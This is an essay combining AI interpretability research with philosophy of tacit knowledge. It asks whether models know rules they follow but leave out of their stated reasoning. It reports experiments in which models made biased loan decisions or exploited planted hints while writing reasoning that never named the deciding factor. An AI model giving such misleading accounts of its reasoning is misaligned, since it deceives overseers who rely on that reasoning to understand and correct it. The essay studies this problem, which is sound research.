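# Whether a model knows or believes a rule that it follows but leaves out of its stated reasoning

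## Two models that follow rules their reasoning leaves out

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Developers and safety researchers read this reasoning to learn why a model gave its answer, but it sometimes misleads them. In some experiments, models have followed a simple rule, in one case almost without exception, while writing reasoning about other things. This raises the question of whether such a model knows the rule, believes it, or has just acquired a habit that fits it. Philosophers asked similar questions about people long before language models, because people can also follow rules they cannot state.

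A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers make one in two stages. First, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Then developers train the network further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that such a system can only predict tokens, because the goal it was trained on does not fully describe what it does.

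Stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text in which a model works towards an answer before giving it. The model generates each token based on the text so far, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but it doesn't necessarily describe what determined the answer. Stated reasoning is faithful if it describes this correctly. A model verbalises a factor when it says in its reasoning that the factor influences the answer; repeating a detail from the question doesn't count. The operative regularity is the pattern in the input that determines what the model does, whether or not anyone has described it.

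### The loan experiment

*Do models say what they learn?* (2025) reports what its researchers called preliminary work on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model with seven billion weights. They wrote a program that invented loan applicants, each asking for $5,000. Each applicant was American or Canadian and had an age, a gender, one of three levels of education, one of five occupations, an income between $50,000 and $65,000, and yearly expenses close to that income. The program drew nationality at random, independently of everything else, so the Canadians were no richer or thriftier than the Americans except by chance. The researchers then labelled every Canadian application "approve" and every American one "reject".

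The model's instructions contained no hint of this. They told it to act as a loan officer, with the main goal of judging whether the applicant would probably repay, and asked for a step-by-step analysis followed by a recommendation to approve or reject.

The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning. For each application, the model wrote eight responses. A program scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. A response could earn up to half a point for its format, up to half a point for giving a valid recommendation, and up to two points for a recommendation that matched the label. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. The scoring therefore gave the model no incentive to hide the basis for its recommendations, and one might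 have expected it to work out the pattern in its reasoning and write it down.

The model learned the pattern within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 applications held back from training, about 99.5% of its recommendations followed nationality. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, hardly more than the 42.8% before training. They typically appeared in a quick recap of the applicant's details, and the model never gave nationality as a reason. When the researchers reversed the labels so that Americans got the loans, the results were essentially the same.

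One pair of loan applications shows what the reasoning contained instead. Both describe a 65-year-old man, an administrator with a bachelor's degree, who earns $63,265 a year and spends $64,355, a deficit of $1,090. When the application called him Canadian, the model wrote that the deficit was "not significant enough to be a major concern", praised his stable job and his education, described $5,000 as small relative to his income, and approved the loan. When the application called him American, the model described the deficit, which it miscalculated as $1,190, as a sign of financial strain. It also wrote that his age suggested he might soon retire, described $5,000 as a significant portion of his income, and rejected the application. Neither piece of reasoning mentions his nationality, and each could pass for an ordinary loan officer's, so the pattern is visible only when the two are compared.

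In hindsight, the researchers found the omission only mildly surprising, because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time. If the model never writes "approve, because the applicant is Canadian", training can't reinforce that sentence.

### Whether the reasoning does any work

Perhaps the model decides its answer as soon as it reads "Canadian", and the analysis it writes has no effect on that answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes two routes by which a prompt can affect an answer. Information can pass from the prompt to the answer through the reasoning, or it can bypass the reasoning.

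The loan researchers tested whether nationality affected the model's recommendations directly or through its reasoning. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the old reasoning word for word, and had the model produce a new recommendation. For example, the model might see a Canadian applicant with an unfavorable analysis written for an American. The recommendation would flip every time if nationality affected it only directly, and never if nationality affected it only through the reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so nationality affected them mostly by shaping the reasoning.

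A commenter on the write-up doubted that this was important. The commenter thought the model has in effect decided before it starts to write, and that the text serves as a stored copy of the decision, which is easier for the network to use than a single word far back in the prompt. With longer or more varied training, the commenter expected the model to learn to rely on that word and ignore its own analysis. Another reader pointed out that the analyses tend to end with what is effectively a verdict, such as a remark that the applicant will probably repay on time, so the recommendation does little more than copy it.

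Two further runs reported in the same discussion bear on these doubts. In the original test, the model could not add to the reasoning, and 85% of recommendations stayed the same. When the experimenter let the model add to it, 75% stayed the same; in one instance the model added a sentence about the applicant's relatively high income and changed its recommendation. When the experimenter deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model finish it, only 37% stayed the same. Nationality evidently keeps influencing the text for as long as the model is writing. In a later run, the trained model had to answer without reasoning, and most of its answers still followed the rule. So the reasoning carries the operative regularity when the model reasons, but the model can also follow the rule without it. I think this favours the cache reading, as it would for any clerk who wrote reports this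 way, though a cache that the model actually consults is still part of how it reaches its answer.

Jia and colleagues define two terms that help describe what is odd about such reasoning. Reasoning is necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if an observer who has it would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. Formally, reasoning is complete when I(P; A | C) is close to zero, where P is the prompt, A is the answer and C is the chain of thought. They note that necessary reasoning can still omit things in the prompt that matter. The loan model's reasoning would probably also do fairly well on completeness, since the recommendation so rarely departs from it. This is possible because the text reflects nationality through a cheerful or gloomy tone. A reader could learn to infer nationality from that tone by studying hundreds of these analyses, but not from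 a single one.

### Other rules, and how far the result reaches

The researchers repeated the training with other rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income (income minus expenses). The model learned nearly all of them, but it never fully learned a rule that approved only applicants whose education stopped at high school. For most attributes, it seldom cited the deciding factor. The exception was net income, which it discussed constantly, both before and after training, and gave as a reason.

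Even there, the model's reasoning could mention the factor but conceal which way it affected the decision. One version of the rule approved applicants who spent more than they earned. Under that rule, the model wrote that one applicant's $90 surplus left little room for more debt, but that another's $940 deficit was "not significant".

That example also shows a weakness in the measurements. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the responses one at a time for use of the attribute in question, so it could not detect that the first model treated similar cases differently. The researchers think their method probably makes the reasoning look more faithful than it is. They also stress that they tested only one model, on rules simple enough to need no reasoning. Its developers had already trained that model to behave acceptably in conversation, so it may have tended from the start to avoid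 citing nationality or gender.

Later work partly addresses the worry about a single model. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, without training any of them to favour anyone. They changed one feature of an application at a time and looked for features that shifted decisions but were cited in the reasoning in fewer than about a third of the cases where the decision flipped. In one loan application, they changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other.

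This case closely resembles the $1,090 deficit, but the effect is much smaller. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, whereas nationality determined nearly all of the loan model's decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues add evidence that models can build opposite justifications from identical figures without being trained on rigged labels.

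### The function-guessing experiment

In the loan experiment, the model still follows the rule after it reasons. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, report a case in which a model seems to lose the rule while reasoning. They had language models guess values of an unknown function f, which maps whole numbers from 0 to 15 to whole numbers in the same range. In the prompt, they told the model that f is a bijection, meaning that no two inputs share an output, then gave some examples and asked for one more value.

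Some of the functions also followed a rule that the prompt left out. For these functions, f(f(x)) = x for every x, and no number maps to itself. For example, if f(3) = 7, then f(7) = 3. Mathematicians call such a function a fixed-point-free involution. The sixteen numbers form eight pairs, and the function swaps the members of each pair.

Suppose the examples are f(3) = 7, f(7) = 3 and f(12) = 5, and the question is f(5). Someone who knows only that outputs never repeat can rule out 7, 3 and 5, but has no reason to prefer any of the thirteen remaining candidates. If they also notice that 3 and 7 swap places, they will answer 12.

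An ideal guesser in the second person's position would put roughly 95% on 12. This assumes that a self-undoing function and an arbitrary bijection were equally likely at the start. An arbitrary bijection can map the three inputs in 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 equally likely ways, so it has a 1 in 3,360 chance of producing exactly these examples. In a self-undoing function, 3 has 15 possible partners, the choice of partner determines f(7), and 12 then has 13 possible partners, so the chance is 1 in 15 × 13 = 195. The examples therefore favour the self-undoing function by 3,360 to 195, or about 17 to 1, which makes it about 95% probable.

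Dalal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in two ways. First they ended the prompt right after the equals sign and read the probabilities the model assigned to the next token, before it had written anything. The correct number was the most probable 21.4% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a random guess among sixteen options. When a listed pair could be reversed to get the answer and the evidence for the rule was strong, the model assigned 98.7% of its probability to the correct answer. Then they asked the model to think step by step and took the final number from its response, which was correct 9.0% of the time.

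In its written reasoning, GPT-4o correctly observed that f is a bijection, so the output had to be one of the unused values. It did not find the swapping rule and guessed among those values. Such a guess is right one time in thirteen in the example above, and one time in nine after seven examples, so 9.0% is about what guessing should produce.

The 98.7% covers only the favourable positions, where there is no matching figure for written reasoning, so the fair comparison is between 21.4% and 9.0%. Dalal and colleagues used one wording of the prompt and small samples, and they call the result suggestive. They compared two ways of reading an answer out of the same model, which does not show that reasoning damaged anything inside it. The contrast also does not extend to the other two models they asked to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both scored near chance, but the researchers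 could not read those models' next-token probabilities directly, and Claude's sampled answers gave almost no sign that it could tell the two kinds of function apart.

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found a drop in accuracy, across 16 models and nine sets of puzzles in which the solver extends a pattern from examples. Direct answers were more accurate than answers with written reasoning by about five percentage points on average. The models were poor at spelling out the pattern and noticeably better at applying one that the researchers supplied. On one set, translating an artificial language, they both inferred the right rule and applied it correctly in 5.32% of cases, yet 16.65% of their reasoned answers were right, so some of those answers must have come from something other than the stated rule.

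But Zheng and colleagues also found that when models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a number before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation grew longer. Any text between the examples and the answer seems to weaken the examples' influence. GPT-4o may therefore do worse partly because its reasoning leads it to a bad guess and partly because the reasoning is long.

Either way, the two experiments differ in whether the final answer follows the rule. The loan model's reasoning never names its rule but still transmits it, and the final recommendation obeys it. When GPT-4o answers immediately, its probabilities lean towards the rule, but when it reasons first, it fails to find the rule and its final answer mostly ignores it. Anyone who credits both models with hidden knowledge has to explain why that knowledge guides what the loan model writes but stops guiding GPT-4o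 as soon as it starts writing.

### Belief, knowledge and know-how

To believe something is to take it to be true, whether or not it is. Someone who believes that a shop closes at five will hurry at a quarter to five, will be surprised to find it open at six, and will say "five" if asked when it closes. People disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner survey positions that range from dismissing the idea as a category mistake to holding that a system that answers questions sensibly must have beliefs behind its answers.

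Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is so, for instance that a shop closes at five. Only truths can be known, so if the shop closes at six, someone who is sure it closes at five does not know that it does. Most philosophers think that knowledge requires more than being right, since a lucky guess can be right.

Know-how is knowing how to do something, whether or not one can explain how. For example, people who can whistle know how to do it, though few could say what their tongue is doing.

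A high score does not show which of these a model has. Millière and Buckner describe a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying capacity that the task is supposed to test. A system can do well for the wrong reasons, or badly because something unrelated interferes. The loan model's 99.5% is a measure of performance, and it is equally consistent with the model knowing a fact about Canadians and with it having a trained response to a word.

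### Three things the loan model might know

The question "Does the loan model know the rule?" is ambiguous, because "the rule" could mean at least three different claims. For comparison, a new clerk could learn the job from the same applications, with a supervisor marking each decision right or wrong.

The clerk might learn that Canadian applications get the label "approve". This labelling claim is true of the training data, so the clerk or the model isn't prevented from knowing it by its being false. The claim is about what the supervisor marks as right, so a clerk could know it and still think the policy absurd.

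The clerk might instead conclude that Canadians repay more reliably. The data don't support this, because they contain no repayments and the program drew incomes and expenses in the same way for both nationalities. The training therefore couldn't teach the model whether real Canadians repay more reliably. The model might still believe they do, since it is asked who will probably repay and is scored higher for approving Canadians. But it could also judge each Canadian applicant a good risk without holding any general view about Canadians.

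The third candidate is that the clerk decides by nationality. The corresponding claim about the model is true, as the 99.5% shows. But this claim is about the model's own conduct, and learning to sort applicants is not the same as learning how one sorts them. A clerk might be sincerely surprised when an auditor presents the figures. Another might accept the figures and still not know what the supervisor's policy had been.

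Testing each claim takes a different question. The model could be asked what label Canadian applicants got in training, whether Canadians default less often than Americans, or what it bases its recommendations on. The published experiment included none of these questions, and a good answer to one would not settle the others. In the discussion under *Do models say what they learn?*, one reader argued that models usually don't know what they learn, and another replied that models can report some of it. They could both be right about the loan model if they meant different claims.

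The model's silence is also stronger evidence against some of the three than against others. A loan officer who believed the repayment claim would have an obvious reason to write it down, since the instructions are about repayment, although a model trained to avoid remarks about nationality might leave it out. Nobody asked for the labelling claim, so its absence is only weak evidence that the model doesn't believe it.

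GPT-4o's case raises similar possibilities. The model might know that f is its own inverse, or only that f(5) is 12, or that its own answers rely on reversed pairs. The rule is true of the function, so the model could know it, but what it writes makes that harder to establish. The loan model's analysis never denies that Canadians get approved, whereas GPT-4o's reasoning treats the answer as an open choice among the unused numbers, even though its next-token probabilities can put nearly all the weight on one number.

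## Fitting a rule, being guided by it, and knowing it tacitly

The loan model's recommendations almost always match the rule "approve Canadians, reject Americans". But something can match a rule without having learned it, as a dropped stone matches the law of falling bodies. At the other extreme, a clerk might read the rule off a card and follow it. Philosophers and linguists have argued for more than fifty years about what, if anything, lies between these two cases.

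### Fitting and guiding

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two grammars of English, one modelled on Latin and one modern, that allow exactly the same strings of words. One Danish school teaches English from the Latin-style grammar and another from the modern one, and the boys from both schools end up talking alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, since both describe it truly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Quine treats guiding as a matter of cause and effect, and he requires the speaker to know the rule and be able to state it. By that test, the only grammatical rules that guide native English speakers are the few they remember from school.

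Quine was arguing against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers know the rules of their grammar tacitly. The view is appealing because native English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who is tall happy?" and never into "Is the man who tall is happy?", yet hardly any of them can say which "is" has to move, or why. Something in the speaker determines which one moves, and Chomsky took it to be knowledge of rules that the speaker can't put into words.

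Quine agreed that speakers have some unconscious habit of building sentences, because they can produce endlessly many that they have never heard. But he objected to Chomsky's view that speakers also tacitly favour one way of grouping the words in a sentence. Two grammars can allow the same sentences but group the words differently. One might divide "feed the cat" into "feed" and "the cat", the other into "feed the" and "cat". In his view, the sentences speakers accept can't show which grouping they favour, because both grammars allow them all. Asking speakers wouldn't help either, because linguists don't yet know what would make an answer right. Quine argued that if there is a fact of the matter, it must show up in some other observable tendency in speakers' behaviour, such as which rewordings or inferences they accept.

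Quine was demanding evidence more than offering a refutation, and he allowed that clearer criteria might change his mind. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a consensus that Chomsky answered Quine, but argues that Chomsky did not.

The loan experiment doesn't settle either part of Quine's test for guidance. The first part requires that the behaver can state the rule. The model never stated its rule while reasoning, but nobody asked it whether it could. The second part requires that the rule causes the behavior. The researchers showed that the word "Canadian" causes approvals, but they didn't show that the model contains something corresponding to the rule and that this causes the approvals.

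### One record, many rules

Saul Kripke raised a related difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. All their sums fit the rule for addition, but they fit equally well a made-up rule, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Any finite record of behaviour fits many rules, which give different answers only on cases outside the record. Kripke's sceptic goes on to argue that no further fact about the person settles which rule they meant, but the weaker point, that the record alone doesn't settle it, is already a problem for anyone who infers a rule from a score.

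Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives an example with neural networks. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and the rule that slit pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. The two rules would classify a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils differently. Budding also describes a real image classifier that recognised horses very well by responding to a watermark that happened to be on every horse picture in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier's high score did not reveal the problem.

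The loan data also fit more than one rule. Every applicant was American or Canadian, so "approve Canadians and nobody else" and "reject Americans and nobody else" agree on all the test applications. They would disagree about a Mexican applicant. The applicants' incomes also differed little, so a rule with an exception for millionaires fits the data too.

A new test case could also help show what GPT-4o has learned about self-undoing functions. Given f(3) = 7, f(7) = 3 and f(12) = 5, a system that had learned the full rule would answer 12 when asked for f(5), but so would a system that only looked for the number asked about on the right of an example and copied the number on its left. Asking for f(9) could distinguish them, because no example has 9 on the right. The full rule still excludes 12, because 12 is paired with 5, and 9, because no number maps to itself, while the copying habit excludes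 neither. If a model put almost no probability on 9 and 12, its behaviour would fit the full rule and not the habit.

New cases help to decide between rival rules only if the rules disagree somewhere. Quine's two grammars never do, and two mechanisms can likewise give the same outputs while working differently inside. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared a model's loan decisions on 1,500 pairs of applications, each pair having one typically White name and one typically Black name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one. These decisions fit the rule "ignore race" very closely, yet the thesis in the paper's title is that the model contains bias that has causal power inside it. Testing that thesis requires looking at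 what happens between input and output.

### Davies's three conditions

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a category between fitting a rule and being able to state it. Budding sets out his account and applies it to language models. Explicit knowledge of rules is at one extreme. An old-style expert system, for example, keeps statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" in a database, retrieves the relevant one and answers from it. Mere conformity, which Quine calls fitting, is at the other extreme. Tacit knowledge lies between them. A system with tacit knowledge has an internal structure that makes its behaviour follow the rule, but it neither states the rule nor stores it as a sentence. Davies in effect keeps Quine's requirement that the rule guiding a system must cause its behaviour, but drops the requirement that the system be able to state the rule.

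His first condition is semantic description, which means that the system's inputs and outputs stand for something. The main one is causal systematicity, which requires that when a group of cases forms a pattern in meaning, a single cause inside the system accounts for all of them. The last is syntactic structure, in a sense unrelated to grammar. The inputs in such a group must share a feature that the system can respond to and that sends them all to their common cause.

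Budding explains the conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist sights with either "Paris" or "Berlin". It produces "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to", and "Berlin" after similar sentences about the Brandenburg Gate. The words stand for things, so the network meets the condition of semantic description. The sentences about the tower also form a pattern, because the right ending for all of them depends on the same fact.

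Such a network could work in at least two ways. In a systematic network, sentences about the Eiffel Tower all activate the same internal component, which leads to "Paris", and sentences about the Brandenburg Gate all activate a second component. A memorising network has a separate link from each training sentence to its answer, even when two sentences are about the same landmark. The two networks behave identically on the training sentences.

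An experimenter can tell the systematic network from the memorising one by altering their internal components. If she changes the systematic network's Eiffel Tower component so that it leads to "Berlin", the answer changes for every sentence about the tower, while the answers about the Brandenburg Gate stay the same. If she changes one link in the memorising network, the answer changes for only one sentence, and its paraphrases still end in "Paris". Only the systematic network has what Davies calls a causal common factor, so only it can have tacit knowledge of where the tower is.

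Nobody could have run this experiment on the Danish schoolboys. It goes a long way towards meeting Quine's demand that any difference between equivalent systems of rules show up in observable behaviour under observable circumstances. The difference does show up here, provided a change to the model's internals counts as a circumstance.

Causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern, so it matters which rule one asks about. The imaginary network might have one component for the Eiffel Tower and another for the Sacré-Coeur, a church also in Paris. It would then tacitly know where each one is, but it would have no single structure for the sights of Paris.

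### Davies's doubt about neural networks

Davies himself denied that neural networks of the usual kind could have tacit knowledge, because he thought they lacked syntactic structure. These networks represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern shifts with context. For example, "coffee" in "drinking coffee" produces a slightly different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee share no feature, they may set off different internal processes, which would then have no single cause.

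Budding replies that this asks for too much. Under her weaker condition, inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical feature, as long as the network places them close together. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers called an embedding, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions, where words with similar meanings are near each other. Budding argues that this nearness serves the purpose Davies gave to the shared feature, because it lets the network detect similar inputs and process them in similar ways.

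But the weakened condition guarantees less than the original. A network can treat neighbouring points in opposite ways. "Canadian" and "American" are close in meaning, and the loan model learned to separate them. Budding grants that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow the same path, and she relies on experiments that edit a model's internals. Those experiments are also her evidence for causal systematicity, so the weakened condition adds little support of its own.

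The dispute hardly matters for a rule that depends on a single word. The first layer of a model like Qwen works as a look-up table that gives each token the same numbers wherever it appears. Context changes those numbers only in later layers. Every Canadian application contained the word "Canadian", so those inputs share a feature in something close to Davies's original strict sense, at least when they enter the network.

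### Editing a fact inside a model

The editing experiment that Budding relies on most is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of how an early language model, GPT-J, handles facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They first looked for where the model stores such a fact by disturbing its internal activity until it no longer predicted the right city, then restoring the original activity bit by bit until the right answer came back. The activity that mattered most was in the middle layers, in components called multilayer perceptrons. Meng's group took these components to work like a lookup table that links the name of a thing to its properties.

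They then rewrote an entry by calculating what a component would have to produce for "Eiffel Tower" for the model to place the tower in Rome, and changing the model's weights accordingly. Most paraphrases of the sentence used for the edit changed with it, while most statements about other things did not. If the component had been one memorised link, only the sentence used for the edit should have changed. In one example that Budding describes, after an edit placed the tower in Berlin, the model stated that people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate. This statement follows from the new location and something else the model had learned about Berlin, so it is not just a paraphrase of the edited sentence. Budding concludes that the edited component acts as a kind of causal common factor, and calls the evidence compelling but preliminary.

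Later work weakened the claim about storage. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places tracing had identified. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the fact was stored, since an edit elsewhere can also change the model's answer. Budding accepts the criticism and suggests that a common factor might be spread over several layers, some of which do the same job.

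The paraphrase results also have a simpler explanation than the one Budding favours. The edit acts at the last word of the tower's name, so it affects any sentence containing the name, whatever else the sentence means. The results therefore show that these sentences share a route through the network, but are weaker evidence that the network groups them by meaning. A sentence about "the tallest structure at the 1889 World's Fair" would be a harder test because it refers to the tower without naming it.

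### Looking for one cause in the loan model

Causal systematicity is the only one of Davies's three conditions that is seriously in doubt for the loan model. The applications and recommendations clearly stand for something, and the repeated word "Canadian" is the shared feature.

The published results show the model following the rule on applications that it had not seen in training, which rules out a memorised link for each application. But there are many possibilities between one link per application and a single cause for all of them. The model might have one mechanism for men and another for women, or it might have learned separate tricks for applicants near retirement, applicants in deficit and applicants with a degree, who together make up nearly everybody. Any of these arrangements could produce the same near-perfect score.

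The researchers' swap test can't show which of these arrangements is correct, because it changed nothing inside the model. Nationality does seem to affect the recommendation both through the written analysis and independently of it. These two routes might branch from a single early decision, or training might have produced them separately.

A commenter on *Do models say what they learn?* inferred from the run in which the model rewrote half of its analysis that hints about the verdict are spread fairly evenly through the text. If so, the commenter suggested, the network should contain some quantity that gradually rises or falls as the analysis proceeds, until it crosses a threshold and produces an approval or a rejection. An experimenter who found this quantity could see which words change it most. The commenter guessed that it would be unimpressive, perhaps little more than a count of words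 like "precarious" and "deficit".

That quantity would be worth finding, but it would represent only the verdict. The model was already approving and rejecting applicants before this training, and it may have used the same quantity then. Altering the model's internal representation of the applicant's nationality would probably flip the recommendations, but that would mainly confirm the finding that nationality matters. The rule is whatever connects nationality to the verdict, so an intervention has to target that connection.

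In this model the connection may be unusually easy to reach. The researchers trained it with a common shortcut called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a comparatively small set of corrections to them. Whatever training taught the model about Canadian applicants is in those corrections. An experimenter could switch them off a few at a time and run several thousand applications through the model after each change. If one small part of the corrections held a single common cause, disabling that part would remove the preference for Canadians among both nurses and mechanics, in surplus and in deficit, and with or without written reasoning. The analyses should also stop being rosier for Canadians. The model should still subtract expenses from income correctly and name the applicant's nationality when asked. If it lost those abilities, the result would show only that the experimenter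 had damaged the model.

Suppose instead that the preference disappeared for people over sixty and remained for everyone else. The model would then have separate mechanisms that together fit the rule, and by Davies's standard it would not tacitly know the rule as a whole. The least informative result would be no change, because if several layers do the same work, the others may compensate for whichever one the experimenter disables. The preference could then persist through each intervention even if the structure behind it were systematic.

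The loan researchers didn't look inside their model. Singhal and Kumar begin to do so with a similar model in *Believe it or Not*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemma model to exploit hints planted in multiple-choice questions. It answered 98% of the questions correctly with the hints and 38% without them, and it never mentioned a hint in its reasoning. They then examined the trained model with interpretability tools that had been fitted to the original, looking for activity that the original would not have shown. An experimenter can use this kind of comparison to find where to intervene. Davies's condition concerns the next step, which is to change the structure and check how many cases change with it.

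### A cause without the concepts

Even if an experimenter found one cause behind all the Canadian approvals, many philosophers would hesitate to call it knowledge. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France seems to require some grasp of what France is and what a capital is, but tacit knowledge in Davies's sense doesn't require a grasp of the concepts in the rule. The speaker who always moves the right "is" may have no concept of a relative clause, and so couldn't consider a linguist's statement of the rule, let alone believe it. Philosophers also doubt that such states are beliefs, partly because the states operate only in a narrow range of circumstances.

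Davies's conditions are also easy to meet when a rule depends on one word. A tiny neural-network spam filter with a single strong connection from the word "lottery" to the junk folder would meet them. Its inputs and outputs mean something to its users, the messages it junks share a feature, and one cause explains why they are all junked. If that is enough for tacit knowledge, then finding tacit knowledge in the loan model would tell us less than the term suggests.

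The complaint about missing concepts has less force against the loan model than against the spam filter, or even the ordinary speaker. Qwen was already a chat model that could write about Canada, credit and loan approval before the researchers trained it. But the structure behind its approvals may not use those abilities. One could test this by replacing the word "Canadian" in an application with a description of the applicant as a citizen of the country whose capital is Ottawa. If the model still approved, that would suggest that what it learned is connected to its other abilities involving the idea of Canada. If the preference vanished, the model would seem to have learned a reaction to a word, and "approve Canadians" would be the experimenters' description of that reaction, using concepts that play no part in producing it.

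Budding acknowledges the objection but sets it aside. She keeps the term "tacit knowledge" because Davies used it and AI researchers already talk this way. She claims only that such structures help cause, and so help explain, what a model does. She leaves open whether a model with such a structure knows anything in a stronger sense.

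## Knowing how without being able to say how

A cyclist who begins to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, which brings the bicycle back under the rider. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi worked out the rule that cyclists follow: for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist has heard of this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright. Polanyi later summed up such cases by saying that "we can know more than we can tell".

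The remark leaves open whether the cyclist knows a truth about speeds and curves but has no words for it, or knows no such truth and is just able to ride. The same question applies to the loan model. If it knows a truth about Canadian applicants, it could in principle report it, but if it has only a skill, there may be nothing to report.

### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently only by first consulting truths or rules. He called this idea the intellectualist legend. On this view, a chef runs through the recipe in his head, perhaps too quickly to notice, and then cooks by it.

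Ryle first assumes the legend's main claim, that every intelligent act needs a prior act of considering a rule. He adds that people can also consider rules well or badly. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he expanded the argument, he imagines a hero about to swim out to a drowning man. The hero could call to mind thousands of maxims, but it would be silly to dwell on a cooking recipe or a rule of logic, so he must choose his maxim intelligently too. But then, by the main claim, he must first consider how to choose a maxim, and before that how to consider the choice, and so on without end, and he could never begin. Since people do act intelligently, the main claim is false.

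The same problem arises after someone thinks of the right maxim, because a maxim is general and they still have to see how it applies to the case. Ryle describes a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tip he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and recites them perfectly but still plays stupidly, because he can't see which tip applies to the position. A further tip about when to use the others wouldn't solve this, because he would have to see how to apply that one too.

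Ryle accepted that people often plan before they act, but he argued that planning can't be the source of all intelligence, since at some stage people must do something intelligent that they haven't planned. He concluded that know-how comes before knowledge of truths, because people need skill to discover truths and to use them.

A language model that reasons in writing fits the legend better than any chef does, because it writes out considerations before it acts. But it writes each word of that reasoning without first reasoning about which word to write. In the loan experiment, nationality had most of its effect at this stage, by influencing which considerations the model wrote down and how pessimistically it described them.

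### Carroll's tortoise

Ryle found the same regress in Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise has Achilles write down two premises from Euclid's geometry. The first is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and the second is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It follows that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts the premises but not the conclusion, and asks Achilles to add a third premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too, but still won't draw the conclusion without a fourth premise, that the conclusion follows from the first three, and so on without end.

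Ryle retells the story with a dull pupil who accepts everything the teacher adds but never sees that the conclusion follows. In his view, knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from some truths to others, and the pupil lacks this ability rather than a fact. People show that they know a rule by reasoning well and catching fallacies.

No reasoner, then, can state every rule it follows. Suppose the loan model had written "This applicant is Canadian, the bank approves Canadians, so I recommend approval." Carroll's tortoise could still demand the rule that connects the first two clauses to the third, and it would be unreasonable to call the reasoning unfaithful for leaving that rule out. But Carroll's argument excuses leaving out only the rule that connects premises to conclusion. The applicant's nationality is an ordinary fact, and the regress doesn't prevent a reasoner from stating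 it as a premise.

### The intellectualist reply

In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that know-how is knowledge of a fact. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride. They based this partly on the grammatical similarity between "knows how to" and "knows where to". Someone who knows where to buy milk knows that a particular shop sells it.

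An obvious difficulty is that a woman who can't ride a bicycle might watch a cyclist while a friend says, truly, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." She would then know the fact but still fall off. Stanley and Williamson reply that she knows it only as an onlooker, whereas a rider knows it under what they call a practical mode of presentation. They compare her to a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire, but doesn't recognize his own reflection. He won't reach for water until he thinks of that person as himself.

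Intellectualists of this kind escape the regress by rejecting the legend. They say that people can use a fact they know without first considering it. *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* (Small, 2017) quotes an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet that Stanley relies on. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, using his knowledge that this opens it without saying so to himself.

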